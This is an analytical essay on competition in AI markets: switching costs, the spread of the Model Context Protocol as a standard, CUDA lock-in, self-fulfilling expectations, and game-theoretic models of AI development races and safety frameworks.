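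On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others. Azure's widely used models at the time came mainly from OpenAI, so many firms using several models may have had only one supplier. OpenRouter data, by contrast, probably overstate how much users switch between suppliers, because the service attracts developers who want to switch easily.

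Buyers show some inertia even when switching sellers requires learning nothing new. Many companies sell access to the same open model, whose weights anyone can download. If buyers cared only about price, a slightly cheaper seller would win nearly all the business. On OpenRouter, a seller that cut its price by 1% gained only about 1.1% more use. Differences in speed and reliability may explain part of this weak response to price.

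It is harder to tell how much customers' data improves the models themselves. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that regulators' fears about data in generative AI are overstated. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, still lists data feedback loops among the risks to competition. But it reports that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers stay in this group for only months.

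That turnover suggests that a large stock of user data is not essential for building a competitive model. On OpenRouter, for example, Anthropic's models were programmers' usual choice until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and took the top position. Anthropic's records of earlier programming work did not prevent this. However, xAI sold its model as a fast and cheap alternative, so those records may still have made Claude better.

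User data may also be less informative for chatbots than for search engines. A click indicates which search result looked useful, whereas someone who stops talking to a chatbot may be satisfied or fed up. Programming gives much clearer feedback, because code passes its tests or fails them. But an AI developer can run those tests without any customers, so a newcomer can easily generate this feedback too.

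### The context flywheel

If competing models are about equally good, the information a model has about its user may matter more. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, call this information context. It includes the user's preferences and past conversations, and the files and live data needed for a task. In their "context flywheel", each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more users, and more users bring more data. If users cannot take their data out of the application, they become locked in.

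This flywheel combines two of the mechanisms above. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergies gives that user better recipes and a reason to stay, but that memory doesn't help someone choosing a chatbot for the first time. To attract new users with better results, the company must also learn things from one user that improve the chatbot for others. Otherwise, the remembered context acts as a switching cost for existing users, and the leader still has to compete for each new customer.

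Bundling can get around this limit. Google has built its Gemini models into its office software, and Microsoft has done the same with Copilot. If a person has kept years of email and documents with one of these companies, its assistant can draw on them from the first use. This advantage comes from an older product, and a rival AI developer cannot match it just by building a better model.

Context makes switching harder only if users can't take it with them. A programmer's code usually sits in files that any coding assistant can read with permission. This may help explain how the code editor Cursor went from nothing to over $100 million in annual revenue in 18 months while competing with companies that had far more user data. The information a chatbot has built up about someone's tastes over hundreds of conversations is harder to move.

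Moure and colleagues hope that open protocols will make context portable. One such protocol, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a shared set of rules that AI applications can use to request data and actions from other services. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services could take 200 separate connections, but with a shared protocol, each of the 30 products needs to support the protocol only once.

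However, MCP can give access only to what companies choose to expose. Slack and Facebook restrict outside access to their data, and an AI company has little reason to share the memories that keep its customers from leaving. A user may therefore be able to connect a new assistant to their calendar easily but not transfer the old assistant's memory.

### How know-how reaches rivals

Much of what a leading company learns reaches other companies. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Gundlach and colleagues credited this design with the largest efficiency gain in their study, and Google's lead in search data did not stop others from using it. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now has more revenue than OpenAI.

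Rivals can also benefit from a popular model's answers through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. If the leader's customers have helped to improve its answers, a rival that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit without having the customers. Some customers are probably doing this with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service.

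Copying of this kind can limit a lead without eliminating it. Suppose customers' data puts the leader 10 points further ahead each year, and copying then removes half of the total gap. The gap is 5 points after the first year, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third, and it never exceeds 10. If copying removes only a tenth of the gap each year, the limit is 90 points.

Rivals that catch up on performance don't automatically win customers. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Buyers may value support, privacy or a familiar brand, or the closed models may have strengths that benchmarks don't measure.

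Distillation also can't copy the context an AI system has about each user. A rival that buys access to a leading model can collect answers to millions of questions, but it doesn't see the information stored about other customers. Copying therefore erodes the advantage a company gets from what it has learned across users much faster than the advantage it gets from what it knows about each one. As models become easier to copy, AI companies have more reason to compete over memory about users and access to their files.

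## How does a technical standard win because people expect it to win?

A technical standard, such as the protocol MCP, is a set of design rules that lets products from different makers work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites an estimate that a typical laptop uses between 250 and 500 such standards. A protocol like MCP is useful only if enough applications and services support it, so a company deciding whether to support it has to guess what other companies will do.

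The adopters in Arthur's model considered how many people had already chosen each technology. Firms choosing a standard also consider what other firms will choose. If every firm expects the others to pick the same standard, each has a reason to pick it too, even if no one has adopted any standard yet, and the expectation comes true.

### Ten firms and two standards

Suppose ten identical firms can each use one of two incompatible standards, X or Y. A firm using X gets a value of 3 plus the number of firms using X, and a firm using Y gets 5 plus the number using Y. If all ten use X, each gets 3 + 10 = 13. A firm that moves to Y alone gets 5 + 1 = 6, so nobody moves, although each firm would get 15 if they all used Y.

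The best choice depends on what a firm expects the other nine to do:

| Other firms expected to use Y | Payoff from X | Payoff from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 15 |

Y is the better standard, so a firm will choose it even if it expects only four of the other nine to join it. But if every firm expects the others to use X, X survives even though switching is free in this example, because no firm wants to be alone on Y.

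Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, studied when firms can escape from this position. Suppose the firms choose one after another, in public, and each knows that all the others prefer Y. The tenth firm will choose Y if the first nine have done so. The ninth knows this, so it will choose Y if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, so every firm switches to Y.

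The switch to Y can fail if firms are unsure what the others want. The first firm to switch gains 2 if the others follow and loses 7 if they don't, so switching makes sense only if the firm thinks the chance that they will follow is above 7/9, or about 78%. All ten firms may want Y while each waits for another to go first. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

A meeting would solve the problem for these ten firms because they agree that Y is better. Real firms often disagree, for instance because one holds patents on X and another has a head start in building products for Y. In such cases, according to Farrell and Simcoe, negotiation in a standards body produces a common standard more often, but competition in the market picks a winner sooner. During that competition, customers who fear choosing the losing standard may wait to buy. For example, the announcement of a rival disc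 format called DIVX temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs.

### When buyers expect one seller to dominate

Expectations can also decide which company leads a market. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) model a market in which buyers guess how many customers each seller will have, and the sellers then decide how much to sell. They keep only the outcomes in which the guesses turn out to be right.

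As an example, take two sellers with identical products and no costs. Ignoring other users, the keenest buyer values the product at 10, and each further buyer values it at 1 less than the one before. Every buyer then adds four times the square root of the number of people they expect to be in the same network. The model's equations give three outcomes:

| Products | What buyers expect | Sales of seller 1 and seller 2 | Profits of seller 1 and seller 2 |
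|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | Seller 1 will dominate | 11.9 and 0 | 142 and 0 |
| Incompatible | Equal sales | 6.8 and 6.8 | 46 and 46 |
| Compatible | Equal sales | 9.0 and 9.0 | 81 and 81 |

In the first row, seller 2 can't attract anyone even by giving its product away. The keenest buyer gains 11.9 by paying for seller 1's product and only 10 by taking seller 2's for free. Buyers' expectations explain this, not the products or their costs, and seller 2 would have dominated if buyers had expected it to.

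Compatibility removes the advantage, since all customers then share one network whichever seller they choose. It would cut seller 1's profit from 142 to 81. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, while weaker firms want it. The two sellers would earn 162 together with compatible products, so seller 2 could still pay seller 1 a fee of 70 to agree to compatibility, and both would be better off.

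Without such a payment, the outcome depends on who is able to act. Any firm can veto a joint standard, but one firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, for example, the computer maker Honeywell wrote a program that let its machines run software made for IBM's.

### Converters and coordinated moves

An adapter, or converter, also changes the ten firms' incentives. Suppose it gives a firm on Y half the usual benefit from each firm still on X. A firm that moves alone then gets 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 10.5, which is still less than the 13 it gets by staying on X. If the converter preserved more than 78% of the benefit, a firm would gain by moving alone. Even the weaker converter makes switching easier if it works in both directions, because a firm would then move if it expected three others on Y rather than four.

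The owner of a popular product may try to stop rivals from making their products compatible with it. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Atari built a converter that let its customers play games written for Nintendo's console, and Nintendo used its rights over an encryption chip to block the converter.

Firms can also switch together, and not all of them have to agree. If five of the ten switch to Y at the same time, each gets 10. A firm that went back to X alone would get 9, so none of the five has a reason to go back. Each of the remaining five gets 8 on X and would get 11 on Y, so they follow. Until they do, the first five earn less than their original 13, which is why someone usually has to organise the move.

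Third Bit's *Setting the Standard* describes how, in May 1886, crews across the American South moved the rails on thousands of miles of track three inches closer together in two days to match the rest of the country. The southern companies had resisted the change for decades because trains couldn't cross the boundary between the two track widths, and whoever controlled the boundary earned money from unloading and reloading the freight.

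### How MCP spread

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the release included free development kits and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services. An MCP server is a program that gives AI applications access to a service. A programmer could connect one of these servers to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and benefit at once, even if no other AI company ever supported MCP. This benefit corresponds to the fixed 3 or 5 in the ten-firm example. It didn't depend on other adopters, so the first step rested largely on merit.

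OpenAI's decision to support MCP in March 2025 had more to do with other adopters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people love MCP", and TechRepublic reported that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supported it immediately, with other products to follow. Moure and colleagues say that OpenAI and Google responded to rapid adoption by outside developers. By adopting MCP, OpenAI could use servers that already existed. If it had created its own protocol, it would have had to persuade the same developers to redo much of their work.

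OpenAI's decision to support MCP in March 2025 changed other companies' expectations. A company writing an MCP server no longer had to bet that Anthropic's largest rival would support the protocol. Dubach (2026), in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, compares the decision to Apple's 1998 iMac, which had only USB ports and pushed makers of printers and keyboards to adopt USB.

But OpenAI didn't set the standard, even though it had the most popular chatbot and had already tried to attract developers with plugins and its GPT Store. The industry adopted a protocol from a smaller rival. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that companies with smaller networks favour compatibility, but not the idea that buyers simply follow the expected leader.

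The writer and technologist Anil Dash argues in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0* (2025) that MCP succeeded because it worked, was open and had everyone's support, even though he thought the specification mediocre and called it "very nearly just a vague set of ideas". He also warned that it did little about security. Dubach later cited research finding that 53% of MCP servers relied on fixed credentials such as passwords, which are easier to steal and reuse than temporary ones.

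A loose specification can be an advantage, though, because programmers can implement it quickly. HTML, which Dash also considers a poor specification, spread in spite of its gaps. Properly separating the effect of expectation from that of merit would require a case where a clearly better protocol arrived and lost, and MCP has had no such rival. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, serves a different purpose. It lets AI agents hand tasks to each other, and many companies support both protocols.

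### Why Anthropic gave MCP away

In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that MCP already had over 10,000 active public servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits. The transfer can't explain that earlier growth, but it could make people more confident that MCP would stay open.

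Katz and Shapiro's model suggests that the owner of a standard would sometimes earn more if it had a competitor. Buyers know that a sole seller will charge high prices once it dominates, so they expect its network to stay small and are willing to pay less for its product. Farrell and Simcoe make a similar point about standards bodies. A small company may refuse to build on a platform if the owner can raise its fees later, so the owner gives up some control to reassure the company. Xerox did this when it gave away Ethernet, the standard for connecting computers in an office.

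Anthropic said that the project's governance would not change, so the same maintainers still ran MCP from day to day. But Anthropic could no longer easily take MCP back. The foundation had 146 members by March 2026, according to Dubach, and 305 by October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Because joining costs a large company little, membership is better evidence of which standard companies expect to last than of how much they use it.

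Actual use has grown too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP requests as in January. The foundation promotes MCP, and the figure partly reflects OpenAI's decision to give ChatGPT users more connected tools.

MCP's maintainers redesigned the core of the protocol in July 2026. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that they had originally designed it for an application communicating with a program on the same computer over a lasting connection. That worked badly for online services with many servers, because one server had to keep a record of what a user had requested earlier. In the new version, each request includes all the information needed, so any available server can answer it.

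Requests from ChatGPT more than doubled in August, so in July they were already up to 49 times the January level. MCP therefore became popular while it used a design that its maintainers were about to replace. They could replace it because developers expected each other to follow the official version. Anyone proposing a rival protocol with the same improvement would have had to persuade the ten firms one by one, whereas the maintainers could announce a date and publish instructions for switching to the new design.

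### A fixed standard with replaceable suppliers

Lock-in to a standard can make it easier to leave a supplier. If a company has built MCP servers for its customer records and calendar, it can connect them to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Moure and colleagues expect this to make AI models more interchangeable. The more established MCP becomes, the less custom work a customer has to repeat when changing models.

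An open standard doesn't guarantee competition. Anyone can build a web browser or an email service using open protocols, yet Google dominates both markets. Moure and colleagues attribute its dominance to better products and the links between its applications. MCP may strengthen the leading chatbots by giving them more tools, and it doesn't by itself stop the context flywheel.

Companies can also restrict access to the models themselves, even when the protocol those models use is open. Anthropic temporarily cut off direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was planning to buy.

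MCP could also split into versions that don't work together. USB-C plugs all look alike, but Dubach points out that their charging power ranges from 5 to 240 watts, depending on the equipment. Microsoft used to adopt open standards and add convenient extensions that worked only with its own products. An AI company could do the same with MCP, and customers who relied on the extensions would be locked in again.

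### CUDA and the hardware lottery

CUDA is a standard that Nvidia still owns. Programmers use this software to run general calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips, or GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2006 and gives it away, but supports it only on its own chips. Programmers wrote software libraries for CUDA because researchers had Nvidia chips, and researchers bought Nvidia chips because the libraries were there.

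CUDA's switching costs explain only part of Nvidia's $130.5 billion in annual revenue. Dubach attributes the revenue to those costs, citing CUDA's four million developers and 15 years of accumulated libraries. But Nvidia also makes fast chips and the networking equipment that joins thousands of them together, and customers would pay for those without CUDA.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2020) argues more broadly that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the key methods for training them by the late 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them too slowly. GPUs, which engineers had developed for video games, suited neural networks well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise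 cats. A year later, according to Hooker, researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Her examples of losers are harder to judge. Capsule networks, a design meant to give AI a better grasp of how the parts of an object fit together, run reasonably well on conventional processors but badly on GPUs, which are optimised for multiplying large grids of numbers. They might have succeeded on chips built for them, or they might have failed anyway. Ideas that lose the lottery are rarely given the test that could settle this. Chip designers have since adapted their products to neural networks, so the fit between the two is now partly deliberate rather than just lucky.

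The best evidence against a CUDA lock-in is that some companies train leading models on chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Many researchers also write their programs in frameworks such as PyTorch, which act as converters because they can translate the same program for several kinds of chip.

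These companies are unusually large, however. Suppose a rival's chips are 30% cheaper and adapting a company's software to them costs $60 million. Switching pays for itself only if the company would otherwise spend more than $200 million on Nvidia chips. A developer with a $20 million chip budget would save only $6 million, a tenth of the cost of adapting its software. Small customers can therefore remain dependent on CUDA long after the largest ones have switched.

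Rival chips are also weaker evidence against Hooker's argument that hardware helps determine which research ideas succeed than they are against Nvidia's lock-in. TPUs are built for the same matrix multiplication as GPUs, and capsule networks run badly on both, so a company can stop buying from Nvidia and still depend on the same family of ideas.

### When AI agents rewrite the software

AI agents are making it much cheaper to move software from one programming language to another. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who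 did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

If agents cut the cost of leaving CUDA from $60 million to $6 million, the move in the example above would pay for itself at $20 million of chip spending instead of $200 million. But neither of these projects moved software between chips. Agents do well at rewriting a program when they can check automatically that the new version behaves like the old one, but CUDA code also has to run fast. If the translated code ran at half the speed, the company would need twice as many of the cheaper chips and would spend 40% more than before.

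Cheap rewriting helps the ten firms mainly by making a move reversible. Lowering the cost of moving isn't enough by itself, since they stayed with X even when moving was free. If the first firm to try Y is stuck there for a year, it needs to be 78% sure that the others will follow. If it can return to X after a month, it risks only a twelfth of the loss, and a 23% chance is enough. Firms might then experiment with Y until enough of them were using it at the same time. They could equally use cheap rewriting to join whichever standard is already popular.

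Standards Law's *Crystal Ball* goes further and asks what an interface standard still adds if AI can write an adapter, test it and repair it when it breaks. It describes a developer who used AI to work out the undocumented controls of a robot vacuum cleaner. On this view, importance will shift from standards for connecting software to agreements about patents, liability and reliability.

So far, agents' ability to write their own connections has not reduced the use of MCP, which grew enormously in 2026 just as they became good enough to do so. An agent can write an adapter for a service only if the company running the service grants access, and a company would rather maintain and secure one official interface than deal with thousands of improvised ones.

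### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

A dispute over Chinese AI models is another test of how easily companies can switch. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026).

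According to the report, companies chose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the job. A company gets these benefits even if nobody else uses the same model. The benefits may grow over time as programmers publish more tools and modified versions for the most widely used models. But the report's examples don't show that companies chose Chinese models because they expected others to.

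The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. That sounds too long, given that half a million lines of code took eleven days and Cursor already lets programmers choose among models from several suppliers. But besides changing code, a company that has trained a Chinese model further on its own data would have to repeat the training on the replacement and check that the answers were still good enough. It would also have to find every product from its suppliers that contains such a model. A few trial replacements would show whether this takes weeks or years.

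The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Farrell and Simcoe include governments and large customers among those who can impose a standard, and the US government is both. A ban could influence companies' choices before it became law, because a company that hopes to win federal contracts would avoid building on a model it might soon have to remove. Companies not seeking federal contracts would still compare price and quality, so American open models would have to compete on those too.

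## Can beliefs about AI progress make themselves true?

A standard can win because companies expect it to win. Expectations about AI might come true in the same way. If suppliers expect chips to improve on schedule, they prepare for it, and if a government expects a rival to race, it may start racing too. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

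For a belief to be a self-fulfilling prophecy, it must change what people do, their actions must bring about the predicted outcome, and that outcome would not have happened without the belief. A prediction that a bank will fail is not self-fulfilling if the bank has already lost its depositors' money, because it would fail anyway. Merton also required the belief to be false at first. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, accepts arbitrary beliefs too, as long as a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

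Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened and take the outcome as proof that the belief was already right. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is why, so he calls it a convention instead. Merton also mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails.

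The third test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Economic historians who study bank runs check whether a bank's finances and outside shocks would have predicted its failure. They treat the failure as a possible self-fulfilling panic only if these factors can't explain it.

### Moore's law and the chip roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years.

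A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software, all from different companies. A lens maker has no customers if it is ready two years before the others, and it holds them up if it is two years late. In the early 1990s the American chip industry therefore began publishing a shared roadmap, which became international by the end of the decade. It listed what each part of the process would have to achieve over the next 15 years and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers and university researchers could see which problems needed solving and by when.

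Moore himself came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The prediction clearly changed what companies did, and the chips they produced made it come true. But the engineers knew that they were keeping the trend going, so by Biggs's definition the industry's roadmap was closer to a convention, such as driving on the left, than to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The roadmap's dates were also often wrong. The 1994 edition forecast chips with 0.13-micrometre features in 2004. Companies treated the date as something to beat and made the chips in 2001. The 2001 edition forecast that the fastest circuits on a processor would run at almost 29 gigahertz by 2016. Overheating stopped the rise in clock speeds in the mid-2000s, and processors in 2016 still ran at about 4 gigahertz. A shared expectation helped companies make physically possible advances at the same time, but it couldn't get them past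 a physical limit.

The last edition of the public roadmap appeared in 2016. By then, each further reduction in size cost more and brought smaller benefits. The number of companies making the most advanced chips had also fallen from about twenty around 2000 to four, and these could make plans with their suppliers privately. Phones and data centres needed different kinds of improvement, so a single set of targets no longer suited everyone. Chips kept improving after 2016, which suggests that the roadmap was no longer essential.

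### Do scaling laws do the same for AI?

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. They found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls smoothly as training compute rises:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

Beliefs about AI progress don't change this relationship, just as predictions about Halley's comet, in Merton's example, don't change its orbit. But they can affect how fast the loss falls, because that depends on how fast companies buy compute, which depends on what they and their investors expect. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the loss falls by 11% in two years. If investors lose confidence and compute takes four years to grow tenfold, the same 11% fall takes four years.

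Scaling laws coordinate the AI industry more loosely than the roadmap coordinated chipmaking. Developers can use them to estimate roughly what a larger training run will achieve, which makes it easier to justify ordering chips and electricity years ahead. But no industry body publishes common targets, and developers keep most of their plans secret. The laws also predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rather than its revenue, so an investor has to believe separately that customers will pay for the improvement.

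China offers a rough comparison. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, most people in Washington and Silicon Valley see scaling as the route to AGI, and most of the funding follows that view. Chinese scientists are more divided, and several prominent ones think that AGI will need a body. Chinese developers also spend far less on compute. However, they have less money and fewer advanced chips, so betting on scaling would make less sense for them whatever they believed, and belief alone can't explain the difference in spending.

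One company's success is sometimes enough to redirect its competitors' investment. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it was built. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. The belief that the approach worked helped the rest of the field catch up, but it wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it was already true.

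### How a race reduces safety

The belief that others are racing could be more dangerous than a belief about chips. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

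A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against that, the team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

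s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 1, including cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

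Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When they know all the capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because above that the second team could gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

Beliefs enter the model through enmity (e), which is how bad each team thinks a rival's victory would be. If two teams that know nothing about capabilities come to see a rival's victory as twice as bad (e rises from 0.5 to 1), the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%, even if the rival has done nothing to justify the change. But the model starts with a race already under way, so it can't explain how one begins. It also assumes that cutting safety always saves time, whereas a real company that did so might lose customers or end up in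 court.

### Racing because others race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a more recent National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses a model to explain why firms might join a race they would all prefer to avoid. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

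Dziuda explained the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025) similarly concludes that the race will stop only if developers have to bear the losses from a catastrophe themselves.

An invented example with two firms shows when this logic depends on belief. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and each firm loses 150 in a catastrophe. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one firm's expected payoff from staying out or building.

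| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival stays out: stay out, build | If the rival builds: stay out, build |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0, 25 | −45, −10 |
| 50% | 0, −25 | −75, −50 |

At a 30% chance of catastrophe, building gives a firm a better result whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore build and get −10 each, although each would get 0 if both stayed out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because they would race whatever they believed about each other.

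At 50%, a firm should build only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to build too. Two firms that would stay out if they trusted each other will race if they don't, so their beliefs about each other can create the race. So the more dangerous AGI seems to developers, the more their decision to race depends on what they expect others to do.

People who favour racing usually describe the rivalry between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think advocates overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks, and that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. If they are right, the situation looks more like the second row.

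The same dependence on expectations can slow a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. They also found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but may make it safer when there are only a few firms, because each can then do more safety work.

### Does talk of a race create one?

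Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing, and could help start a real one. They expected a race to make conflict more likely and to encourage developers to cut corners on safety. But they thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

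There is good evidence that Americans have since used the idea of a race to influence policy. In 2017, as Transformer recounts, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to argue for giving OpenAI billions of dollars of public money. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies in both countries use such arguments to resist regulation.

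It is harder to show that the talk changed the outcome. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The American government also hasn't always acted as if it were in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

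The evidence is weakest for the step in which American talk leads China to race. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. China's latest five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously. According to Transformer, the government has not tried to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would require. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, but might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

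Arbel and Tokson describe how, when one country invests more to protect itself, another could see a threat and respond in a way that seems to prove the first was right to worry. Merton gave almost the same account of two nations that think war is inevitable and arm themselves until it comes. Transformer reports a small example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens with a declaration of a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

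The strongest objection is that the rivalry would exist anyway. The United States and China already compete over trade, technology and Taiwan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) places their AI competition within that older rivalry and questions whether "arms race" is the right term for what may be ordinary military modernisation. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that competition over AI would be broad because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Countries would want it for their factories and armies even if nobody had called it a race.

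Companies need even less encouragement to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an assessment that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, researchers and investors, and would still do so if China had no AI industry.

Applying the historians' method for bank runs here means subtracting whatever these ordinary motives can explain. They explain most commercial competition and much military spending, but they explain much less well why governments would treat AGI as a prize that only one country can win, or why officials would accept lower safety to get there first. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". If the belief in a race is making itself true, the effect is likely to show up in decisions like these.

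### The spread of safety rules

Expectations can also spread caution. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy listing the dangerous abilities it would test its models for and the safeguards each ability would require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, now usually called frontier safety frameworks, and governments then adopted the idea.

| Date | Step | What it asked of developers | Legal force |
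|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | First three company frameworks | Set their own danger thresholds and safeguards | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, initially signed by 16 companies | Publish a framework by February 2025 | None |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Write a framework, follow it and report to regulators | A voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act |
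| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Binding, with fines |

Each step probably made the next one easier. By 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, up from three before the Seoul summit. A company that already has a framework loses little when a law requires one, and it gains if the law makes its rivals write one too. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Legislators could also copy an existing practice instead of inventing a new one.

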